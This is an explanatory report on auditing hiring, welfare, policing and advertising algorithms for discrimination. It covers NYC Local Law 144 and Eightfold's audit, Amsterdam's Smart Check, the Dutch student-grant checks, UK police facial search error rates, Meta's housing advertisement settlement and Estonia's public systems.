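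The outsider has to choose the test set because the vendor could otherwise try several and publish only a proof of a pass. If a model would pass on 30% of random samples, a vendor that secretly tries five has an 83% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.7⁵). The commitment also does not show that the hospital runs the same model. To show that, the vendor would have to attach to each score a proof that the committed model produced it. Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model, so this is easier for a small credit model than for a large language model.

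Proving that the ratio is above 0.8 also leaves most of the legal questions open. A model designed to take points off women's applications could still select 50% of men and 42% of women, a ratio of 0.84. The vendor could also prove that changing the recorded sex would not have altered any decision in the test set, but that would not rule out a proxy such as career breaks. Neither proof would show that the score predicts good work or that no less discriminatory alternative exists. An auditor also cannot use a proof to explore an unexpected pattern, because it covers only the statement specified beforehand.

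### The disclosures an audit needs

An auditor rarely needs everything at once, and most of what they need does not have to become public.

| Disclosure | What it allows | Who needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants and selections by group, job, stage and version | Measuring the disparity | The public, with very small groups protected |
| Individual inputs, scores, decisions and group labels | Checking the totals and finding where the gap arises | The auditor |
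| Pass marks, filters and the dates they changed | Separating the vendor's choices from the deployer's | The auditor |
| A way to run the model on altered records | Testing the effect of sex, race or a proxy | The auditor, who can do this without the code |
| The prediction target, training data and evidence of accuracy | Judging the justification and building alternatives | The auditor or a court's expert |
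| Source code | Finding hidden rules and faults in the calculation | The auditor, if the other evidence leaves a specific question |

Source code comes last because it has often been less informative than other evidence. The Houston teachers' expert had code but could not reproduce the scores. Auditors read pymetrics' code and found that it calculated the four-fifths rule correctly, but only records of real applicants revealed the positions that failed the rule. ProPublica did its analysis without any code.

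Code becomes more important when an auditor suspects a deliberate penalty, or when the software that prepares the inputs may be misreading applications. A search for alternatives requires the training data and enough detail to retrain the model or build a close copy. Those requests involve trade secrets, and a company can reasonably insist on confidentiality before it agrees to them. It has a much weaker case for withholding the first row of the table, since the number of women it rejected is not part of its formula.

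## Mandatory bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires some employers to publish the rates at which their hiring software selects men, women and people of each race. The city council passed the law in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law in the world to mandate independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Researchers and state auditors have found that few employers publish an audit, many published audits are hard to interpret, and the city has done little to enforce the law.

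### What employers have to do

The New York City Administrative Code's *§ 20-871 Requirements for automated employment decision tools* forbids employers to screen candidates with such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The law covers hiring and promotion for jobs at an office in the city and remote jobs attached to one. The employer is responsible for compliance, although the vendor may arrange the audit.

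Many tools fall outside the law's definition. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, detailed the definition in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool meets it only if a computer determined at least part of how the tool chooses and weighs its inputs. The definition also requires that the employer rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule other conclusions.

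If a machine-learning model produced the hospital's scores, the law would apply, because the hospital rejects everyone below 70 without reading their forms. It would not apply if a person had written the whole formula by hand, even one designed to take points off women's applications. The hospital could also avoid the law by weighting the score, the cover letter and the references equally, since the score would no longer outweigh the others. The law also exempts software that searches stored CVs for people who have not applied for a specific job.

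The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, for a total of 23 ratios in the city's examples. The published summary must give the number of people in each group, their selection or scoring rates, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

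The data should come from real applicants, but an auditor who has too few of them may use test data instead. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guidance document, sets no standards for test data except that the summary should explain their source. It also forbids auditors to estimate anyone's race or sex. Auditors therefore cannot use a method such as BISG to infer real applicants' race, although their test data may describe invented applicants.

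Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. Candidates can request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

Under *§ 20-872 Penalties* of the New York City Administrative Code, fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues calculate in *Null Compliance* (2024) that one continuing violation could lead to fines of up to $547,500 a year. They add that the law does not specify whether a violation means one system, one job posting or one applicant.

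The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. One of the example audits in the city's rules includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, though it is based on only 12 people. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's anti-discrimination law. The audit also does not have to cover age or disability. An audit limited to the required categories would not have shown the 15,000 people who joined the age discrimination claim against Workday how older applicants fared.

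### Reading Eightfold's audit of March 2026

Eightfold, the vendor facing the *Kistler* suit, rates applicants from zero to five stars. Its *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) is more detailed than many summaries. These are its main entries.

| Item | Published entry |
|---|---|
| Auditor | BABL AI, a firm in Iowa |
| Who ran the tests | Eightfold, in January 2026 |
| Data | Assessments from January 2024 to December 2025 |
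| Women at or above the median score | 62.8% of 10.4 million |
| Men at or above the median score | 60.5% of 13.4 million, a ratio of 0.96 |
| Lowest ratio by race or ethnicity | 0.94, for Asian candidates |
| Lowest ratio for a combination | 0.88, for Asian women and white men |
| Records with unknown sex | 75.0 million |
| Records with unknown race or ethnicity | 85.6 million |
| Auditor's opinions | Pass on disparate impact, governance and risk assessment |

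All the published ratios are well above 0.8, but they leave out most of the records because sex is unknown for 76% of records and race or ethnicity for 85%. Suppose half of the records with unknown sex belong to women, and that 60% of the men in this group reached the median but only 43% of the women did. The ratio for women across all records would then be 0.79. The summary gives no evidence that this happened, but readers can't rule it out because Eightfold does not report the scoring rate for people who left the question about their sex blank.

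Under the city's rule, the rate is the share of people who score above the median, while Eightfold's definition also includes those who score exactly at the median. This can matter because half-star steps allow only 11 possible scores, so many candidates may tie at the median. Here is an invented example with 100 people in each group.

| | Below the median score | At the median score | Above the median score |
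|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 35 | 25 | 40 |
| Group Y | 35 | 35 | 30 |

Both groups have a rate of 65% under Eightfold's definition, so the ratio is 1.00. Under the city's definition, the rates are 40% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.75.

The summary also combines data from Eightfold's customers, so it could hide disparities at particular employers or in particular jobs. It doesn't include the number of stars an applicant needed to reach the next stage at any employer.

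Some of the text on Eightfold's web page conflicts with its tables. Eightfold writes that women scored at higher rates than men in every racial group, but its table gives 62.1% for Asian women and 64.1% for Asian men. It also refers to more than 29 million assessments with self-declared demographic data, while its tables imply about 25 million. These mistakes do not change the ratios or appear in BABL AI's signed opinion, but a careful check of the page should have caught them.

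Eightfold acknowledges that no audit can certify a model as free of bias, and that this one did not determine whether the law covers the model. Its AI interviewer has a separate audit.

### Testing a system or checking the company's tests

Eightfold ran the tests for BABL AI's audit, whereas the pymetrics auditors tested the software themselves. An auditor who runs the tests can choose the data and try calculations that the company never considered.

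An auditor can instead start from the company's own results and judge whether they meet a set of criteria. BABL AI models this method on financial auditing, where a company prepares its accounts and the auditor checks them against invoices and bank records. For the risk assessment, BABL AI reviewed screenshots, meeting minutes and spoken testimony from the staff who maintain Eightfold's list of risks. For governance, it checked that someone was responsible for managing bias, that their duties were clear, and that they had carried them out.

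This approach is cheaper and can be rigorous if the auditor goes back to the underlying records. If a vendor leaves its worst-performing customer out of the data, an auditor who extracts the data from the vendor's system has a good chance of noticing. An auditor who receives a finished table will probably miss it, unless they compare the number of assessments with another source, such as customer invoices.

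The city requires a bias audit to calculate the ratios but does not specify who must do the arithmetic. Eightfold's summary does not state whether BABL AI recalculated them from the raw records. The "pass" next to "disparate impact" therefore shows that the auditor accepted the figures, but not how thoroughly it checked them.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

To study compliance, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

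Those are 5% and 3% of the employers, but the researchers could not conclude that the others had broken the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Some employers may also have complied in ways the students could not see, such as by emailing notices. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell a violation from a lawful exemption.

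The definition causes much of the problem. It depends on how much weight an employer gives to a score, so two employers can use the same model and only one may need an audit. Applicants cannot see that weight and have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt.

Employers also have a reason not to publish a poor ratio, because it could help rejected applicants sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion over whether to publish may explain why nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8.

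For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The interviews cover only the law's first months, some auditors declined to take part, and some of the researchers had earlier commented on the draft rules for campaign groups. But their account fits the low number of published audits. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the proposed rule, had warned that most applicants scored by software would probably have no protection.

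### What 116 published audits contain

The largest study of the audits is *Auditing the Audits* (2025). Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The researchers could not find the date of the tool's first use, which the law requires, in 86% of audits, or the type of job in 62%. In 83% of audits, sex or race was missing for some applicants, and in several, far more applicants lacked this information than had it.

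To see how much the missing data mattered, Gerchick and colleagues recalculated each ratio as if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is an extreme case, since the same people cannot belong to every group at once. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%, which is still high enough to make a reported pass doubtful in many audits.

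Test data appeared in 16% of the reports. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually give every group a similar rate, whatever the real tool does, so such an audit cannot show whether the tool discriminates.

Some employers' figures may be based on other companies' applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same calculations. The rules allow employers to share an audit if each contributes its own data or is new to the tool, but readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

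In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier sample that Wright and colleagues collected, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, because a single audit can contain 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of such audits would include at least one that did. Neither figure is a good measure of how many tools discriminate, because many of the groups are small and employers with poor results have reasons not to publish.

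### How the city has enforced the law

DCWP's then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga described the department's approach as "education-first" and said it had not received many complaints.

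The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

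Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced the apparently duplicated HireVue results. They say the 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department was therefore checking only employers that had published something.

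Complaints could hardly fill that gap, because applicants cannot easily complain about software they don't know an employer is using. The city received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an online guide for businesses. The guide misstates which jobs the law covers, so its figures need some caution, but this one is consistent with Mayuga's testimony. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached DCWP. The sample was small, at 12 calls according to the guide, but nine misdirected calls is still a poor result. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

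DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because the department had mostly waited for complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, and promised clearer instructions, staff training and more use of the city's technology experts. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It did not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

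Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026, and the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has increased its budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, names algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

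These changes make the department more likely to look for employers that have skipped an audit. A fine for each day of use would deter employers if they expected to pay it. However, more inspectors can't act against an employer that gives a score only modest weight, because the law's definition exempts that employer. They also can't penalise a poor ratio, because the law sets no minimum.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

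The employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, and DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. Under its rules, auditors are not independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a direct or significant indirect financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently does not count as such an interest, since otherwise no paid auditor could qualify.

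Eightfold paid BABL AI a fixed fee that did not depend on the auditor's opinion. This removes the most obvious incentive to approve a bad tool, but the client still decides whether to hire the same firm next year. An employer that dislikes a result can also commission a second audit and post that one instead, because the law requires it to post only the most recent audit.

Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", sometimes when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Readers cannot tell whether this is because the auditor was lenient or because clients fixed problems before the final report or stopped using tools that failed.

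Financial auditors also depend on fees from the companies they examine. But as Groves and colleagues point out, functioning audit regimes in other fields have professional standards and a body that deals with malpractice. Local Law 144 requires publication but creates neither. BABL AI's lead auditors hold certification from ForHumanity, a private scheme, but the city does not require it.

### Whether the law has been worth having

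The argument for the law is that it was a first step, and that publishing audit results would achieve some of the aims of regulation. On this view, a market for audits would develop and spread good practice. Job seekers would avoid unfair employers, and vendors would improve their tools to protect their reputations.

A market for bias audits has developed. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors and 22 vendors, although three auditors produced 56% of the reports. There is also some evidence that the law leads vendors to test their systems. Eightfold cites the legal requirement as one reason it commissions an audit every year.

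The evidence that testing has made tools fairer is much weaker. Nobody measured the same tools' disparities before the law, and pymetrics was already testing its models by then. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023, and some of those successors appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier report. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had changed.

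Job seekers have gained little. Wright and colleagues found the audits hard to locate and use, and an applicant who needs work may have no better option than to apply to an employer with a poor impact ratio. The reputational pressure also falls on the wrong companies, because an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 attracts criticism while one that publishes nothing avoids it.

The law's main strength is that it made employers publish their audit results. Without this requirement, researchers could not have identified random test data, duplicated results or missing groups. The law has been a useful experiment in regulation, but so far there is little sign that it has protected applicants.

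### Making a published result checkable

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws, several of which would let a reader check a company's figures instead of trusting them. For a tool like Eightfold's, the most useful additions would be these:

- *The full range of scores.* A table of how many people in each group received each of the 11 possible scores would let anyone calculate the ratio at any pass mark. It would also settle whether counting people at the median made a difference.
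- *Results for people with unknown sex or race.* Their scoring rate, along with the highest and lowest ratios that the missing data allow, would show how secure a pass is.
- *The number of employers and jobs.* The vendor could withhold customers' names but state how much data each contributed and how many had a ratio below 0.8 on their own.
- *The version of the tool.* Readers need this to compare one year's audit with the next.
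- *The auditor's own work.* The report should state who extracted the data, who calculated the ratios, and which figures the auditor recalculated.

Employers should also file their audits with the city, which could publish them all in one place. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. A permanent public register would preserve those results and show when a second audit had replaced an unfavourable first one.

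A register of audits alone would not show which employers consider themselves exempt. The city could require every employer that scores applicants with software to file either an audit or a short statement of why it does not need one, including how much weight it gives the score. The statement would take an exempt employer little effort, and inspectors could compare it with what the employer's recruiters actually do.

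## Published audits of benefits, policing and advertising systems

New York's law applies only to hiring and promotion. Governments and companies also use algorithms to select welfare applicants for investigation, find faces that resemble a suspect's, and decide who sees a housing advertisement. Five published examinations of such systems, four European and one American, differ widely in what the auditors could see and in what the systems' owners did afterwards.

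### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each new welfare application and can refer it to an investigator, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. From 2019 the city developed a model called Smart Check to make these referrals instead. The city wanted fewer people to be investigated, a larger share of investigations to find faults in the application, and the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

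Smart Check based its risk scores on 15 features, such as previous benefit claims, assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged scores above 0.56. The features did not include sex, nationality or age. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes how it examined the model. Its reporters requested the code and documents in January 2023, and the city complied immediately. Data protection law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so the reporters designed tests and city staff ran them on the real data. The reporters received tables of correct and incorrect flags, split by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood. They had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results,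 but the reporters saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers.

For the original model, four ways of comparing Dutch and non-Dutch applicants gave these results.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
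| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted all groups to bear the burden of needless investigations equally. The third measure, the false positive rate, would have served that aim better, because the city's measure includes faulty applications in its total. Those applications can't be wrongly flagged, so including them makes the rate look lower, especially for a group that submits more of them. Non-Dutch applicants fared 29% worse than Dutch applicants on the city's measure and 70% worse on the false positive rate.

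Before using the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-investigated the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article from the same investigation. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which system owners rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

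The developers then gave less weight in training to past cases where a non-Western applicant had deserved an investigation, and more weight to cases where a non-Western applicant had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and the City of Amsterdam stated in a public register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

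However, the city had not checked whether the model treated parents differently. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and the correction widened that gap. Fairness measures conflict when base rates differ, as in the COMPAS dispute, but a change can still improve several at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

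The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other people. It also sent more people to investigators instead of fewer. Internal tests had suggested it would be 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but it was no better than they were at finding applications that deserved investigation.

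The system probably flagged too many applicants because its threshold suited the training data, in which more than half of the cases had deserved an investigation. Caseworkers flag only about 7% of applicants. The city could have raised the threshold, but the difference between the two populations does not explain why the direction of the bias reversed.

Chance might be part of the answer. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. A z-test gives 1.4, which is too low to be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, the city would have needed about 3,200 people of each sex. At the pilot's pace, this would have taken about a year, roughly the extra time the project's manager wanted.

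In November 2023 the city's alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop in March 2022, arguing that the experiment was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

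Caseworkers now make all the referrals again, although the city's analysis had found bias in their decisions too. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city has postponed a promised study of that bias several times.

### Home visits to Dutch students

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. To catch students who only pretended to have moved out, it gave every recipient risk points for age, type of education and distance from the parental home. Staff then chose whom to visit from the resulting list. A student who failed the check had to repay money and sometimes pay a fine.

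In June 2023 journalists asked lawyers about such cases and reported that 367 of the 376 students they had represented had a migration background. The first report by Algorithm Audit repeats this figure. Students who hire lawyers are not a random sample of those checked, so the figure could suggest bias in the checks but not prove it. The minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that DUO could not confirm or refute the figure because it held no direct data on students' migration background. The minister stopped the risk-based checks immediately and switched to random ones.

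DUO commissioned Algorithm Audit, a non-profit organisation, to investigate. The auditors at first had no data on students' origins. For Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the national statistics office supplied totals for 1,401 groups of students, using its own records of where they and their parents were born. Neither DUO nor the auditors needed to see any individual's origin. The most representative data come from 2014.

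| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high-risk by the points system | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Visited at home | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visit found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| DUO concluded there was misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high-risk and 6.2 times as likely to receive a visit. They were three times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing wrong.

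Distance and education acted as proxies for a non-European background. More than 40% of the students who lived within a kilometre of their parents, but not with them, had this background, compared with 11% of those who lived more than 50 kilometres away. Students on the lowest vocational courses, who also got more points, disproportionately had a non-European background. Age had the opposite effect, because the system gave younger students more points and students with a non-European background tended to be older.

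The staff's choices added more to the disparity than the points did, so an audit limited to the points system would have missed most of it. Even among students with a high-risk rating, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be chosen for a check. The auditors found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and suggested that work instructions might be responsible. For example, staff did not visit student houses, and they considered whether a student was registered with relatives.

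The table implies that DUO found misuse in about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background and 17% of visits to everyone else, which DUO's defenders could cite in its favor. Algorithm Audit attributes the high share of students with a non-European background among those caught largely to excessive checking. But extra visits alone would increase the number of cases found, not the share of visits that found misuse. The gap could reflect a real difference in misuse, better information about some students, or bias in how inspectors judged what they saw. The auditors could not separate these explanations because the random samples were too small to compare misuse between groups.

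The samples were large enough to test the points system. *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a letter to parliament from the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW), reports that age and education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and only for students in higher education. DUO had drawn these samples in 2014 and 2017, so it could have looked for the weakness years before the scandal.

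The government apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024. That October a court excluded the evidence in one student's case because DUO had obtained it through discriminatory selection. The ministry expected to lose similar cases, and in November it decided to cancel every fine and repayment that had resulted from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. The decision affected about 10,000 students, at a cost of €47 million plus €14 million for administration.

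The government also accepted liability for damages in Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), dated 2 April. It plans to offer €500 to each of about 12,000 people who had a home visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest to each of about 10,000 who were penalised. People in the second group can ask for an individual assessment instead. The ministry expects the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to finish in 2030. Some of the money will go to people who misused the grant, because the ministry treats all the evidence as unlawful.

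### Police facial searches in the United Kingdom

British police can use retrospective facial recognition to compare a photograph from a security camera, phone or social media account with more than 16.5 million facial records in the Police National Database. They ran 252,798 of these searches in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office. The searches are separate from the live cameras that scan crowds.

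The National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) tested the database's matching software for the Home Office, the interior ministry. The laboratory could run the version police were using, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5. Its results, published in December 2025, include the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a possible match. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives these rates.

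| Person in the photograph | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

In 10,000 such searches, the software would wrongly suggest someone about four times if the photographs showed white people, about 40 times if they showed Black men and about 990 times if they showed Black women. An auditor who tested only for race would have had a single figure for Black people, and would have missed that the rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men.

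Officers are supposed to compare the images and look for other evidence before making an arrest, so a false match need not lead to a wrongful arrest. The number of false matches in practice also depends on how many searches involve people who are not in the database.

Facial recognition error rates also depend on the matching threshold, the minimum similarity score two faces need before the software reports a match. Raising the threshold removes false matches but also some real ones. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) notes that the racial disparity appears at some settings, so an error rate describes the software only at the setting that produced it.

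The same newspaper reported in December 2025 that police leaders had raised the threshold in 2024 after learning of the bias, then reversed the decision when forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to police documents it cited, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. These figures do not show how many of the lost matches were correct. To judge the trade-off, the police would have needed to count how many real suspects they would miss at the higher threshold and how many innocent people in each group they would spare from a false match.

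In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner at the data protection regulator called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office about this earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the tested version of Cognitec's software dates from 2020 and that the company had since released several updates. The Home Office responded that it had bought a different algorithm and would test it in 2026.

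The problems had not ended by November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises press coverage of a report by the police inspectorate, which found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence. Others uploaded blurred photographs or images with several faces. The laboratory test of the software's error rates could not show what officers do with a match, so the inspectorate's visits were also necessary.

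The government announced new laws on police use of facial recognition on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises safeguards and an independent watchdog.

### Meta's housing advertisements

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram chooses an eligible audience, but Meta's software selects which of those people see the advertisement. In 2019 Muhammad Ali and colleagues showed from outside the company that this selection could produce large disparities. They bought job advertisements with identical targeting and read the audience figures that the platform gives every advertiser. Advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female.

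In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements, alleging that both its targeting tools and its delivery software discriminated. Meta settled at once and paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act. It also agreed to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system to reduce disparities in delivery.

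Meta's system compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but 58% of the viewers so far, the variance is 8 percentage points. The system then adjusts its bids in the automatic auctions for advertising space so that more of the remaining views go to men. Meta estimates race and ethnicity from names and locations, so the measured gap for these groups can differ from the real one.

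The settlement required Meta to bring the variance to 10% or less by the end of 2023 for 91.7% of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. Up to 19% of advertisements could exceed the 10% limit for race or ethnicity without breaching the target. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was to check Meta's compliance repeatedly, and a federal court was to supervise the agreement.

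These repeated checks suit advertising because Meta's software and its users change constantly. They require internal records of every delivery, which no outside researcher has. But the comparison uses the eligible audience as its baseline, so it cannot detect a disparity that an advertiser creates by choosing that audience. Meeting the target also does not show that more people from any group found a home.

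The settlement scheduled the court's supervision to end on 27 June 2026. Once the agreement's term ends, it no longer requires Meta to meet its targets or submit to outside review. Federal agencies have abandoned disparate-impact enforcement, which makes a second federal case unlikely. Researchers can still repeat the 2019 experiment by buying advertisements, which would be the obvious way to check whether delivery becomes more unequal again.

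### Estonia's public systems

Estonia had more than 140 AI projects in its public sector by 2024. Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office of Estonia's *Report on Auditing Discrimination and Bias within Estonian Public Sector ADM Systems* (2024) examines three of them:

- *Bürokratt* is a network of chatbots that answer questions on government websites.
- *OTT* predicts how likely an unemployed person is to find work within a year, and helps counsellors at the unemployment insurance fund to plan support.
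- *ABC Gates* compare a traveller's face with the photograph stored in their passport.

The auditors read policies and research, spoke with three experts, and sent questions to the bodies involved with each system. They had no records of decisions or errors, so they could not calculate any disparities. The economic affairs ministry, which is responsible for Bürokratt, was one of their project partners. The interior ministry could not answer their questions about the border gates because it was still at an early stage of mapping its AI systems, so the auditors had to assume that the gates had no bias tests.

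They found that none of the three systems had a procedure for detecting bias or a specific assessment of its effects on equality. The experts had never considered discrimination before, yet they said it could not occur in their systems. OTT's owner reasoned that a human makes the final decision. That is poor reassurance, since staff handling Dutch student grants made the disparity there much worse.

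The report's finding that nobody had identified a case of discrimination is therefore almost no evidence of fairness. The fund's data include gender, education and health restrictions, and its counsellors see predictions that their clients do not see. The fund also knows who later found work, so an auditor with access to its records could check whether the predictions are calibrated for both men and women.

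Even the documents contained issues that the auditors could have pursued further. Travellers in wheelchairs cannot use the border gates and must go through ordinary border control. The Bürokratt chatbot worked only in Estonian, although many residents speak Russian as their first language. The auditors recommended adding English, but did not treat either restriction as possible discrimination. This may be partly because Estonia's Equal Treatment Act does not cover age or disability in public services.

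The audit led mainly to proposals for specific legal rules on discrimination by automated systems, clearer responsibilities, training for officials, and an impact-assessment checklist for the next stage of the project. These are sensible for a government that has not started testing, but a checklist will not reveal a disparity without data.

### Whether tests before use predict live results

The Amsterdam case is the only one of the five with comparable results from before and during live use, and the earlier results were wrong about both fairness and accuracy. There were also pymetrics models that passed before release but failed among real applicants. These findings are good reason not to rely on tests done before use, though two systems are too few to show how often such tests fail.

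Amsterdam's first test revealed a large bias before the model had affected anyone. The city's mistake was to correct the model for one characteristic and treat the improved figures as a forecast. The researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. This is true of the final effect on people, but it understates what earlier tests can do.

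It would be better to set the pilot's size in advance, as researchers do in medical trials, based on the smallest gap that would make the owner stop. Caseworkers should decide the same applications independently during the pilot, so that the owner can compare their decisions with the model's. Published accounts of Amsterdam's pilot differ on whether this happened. Pulitzer Center describes human reviews in parallel, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers.

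### What made the owners act

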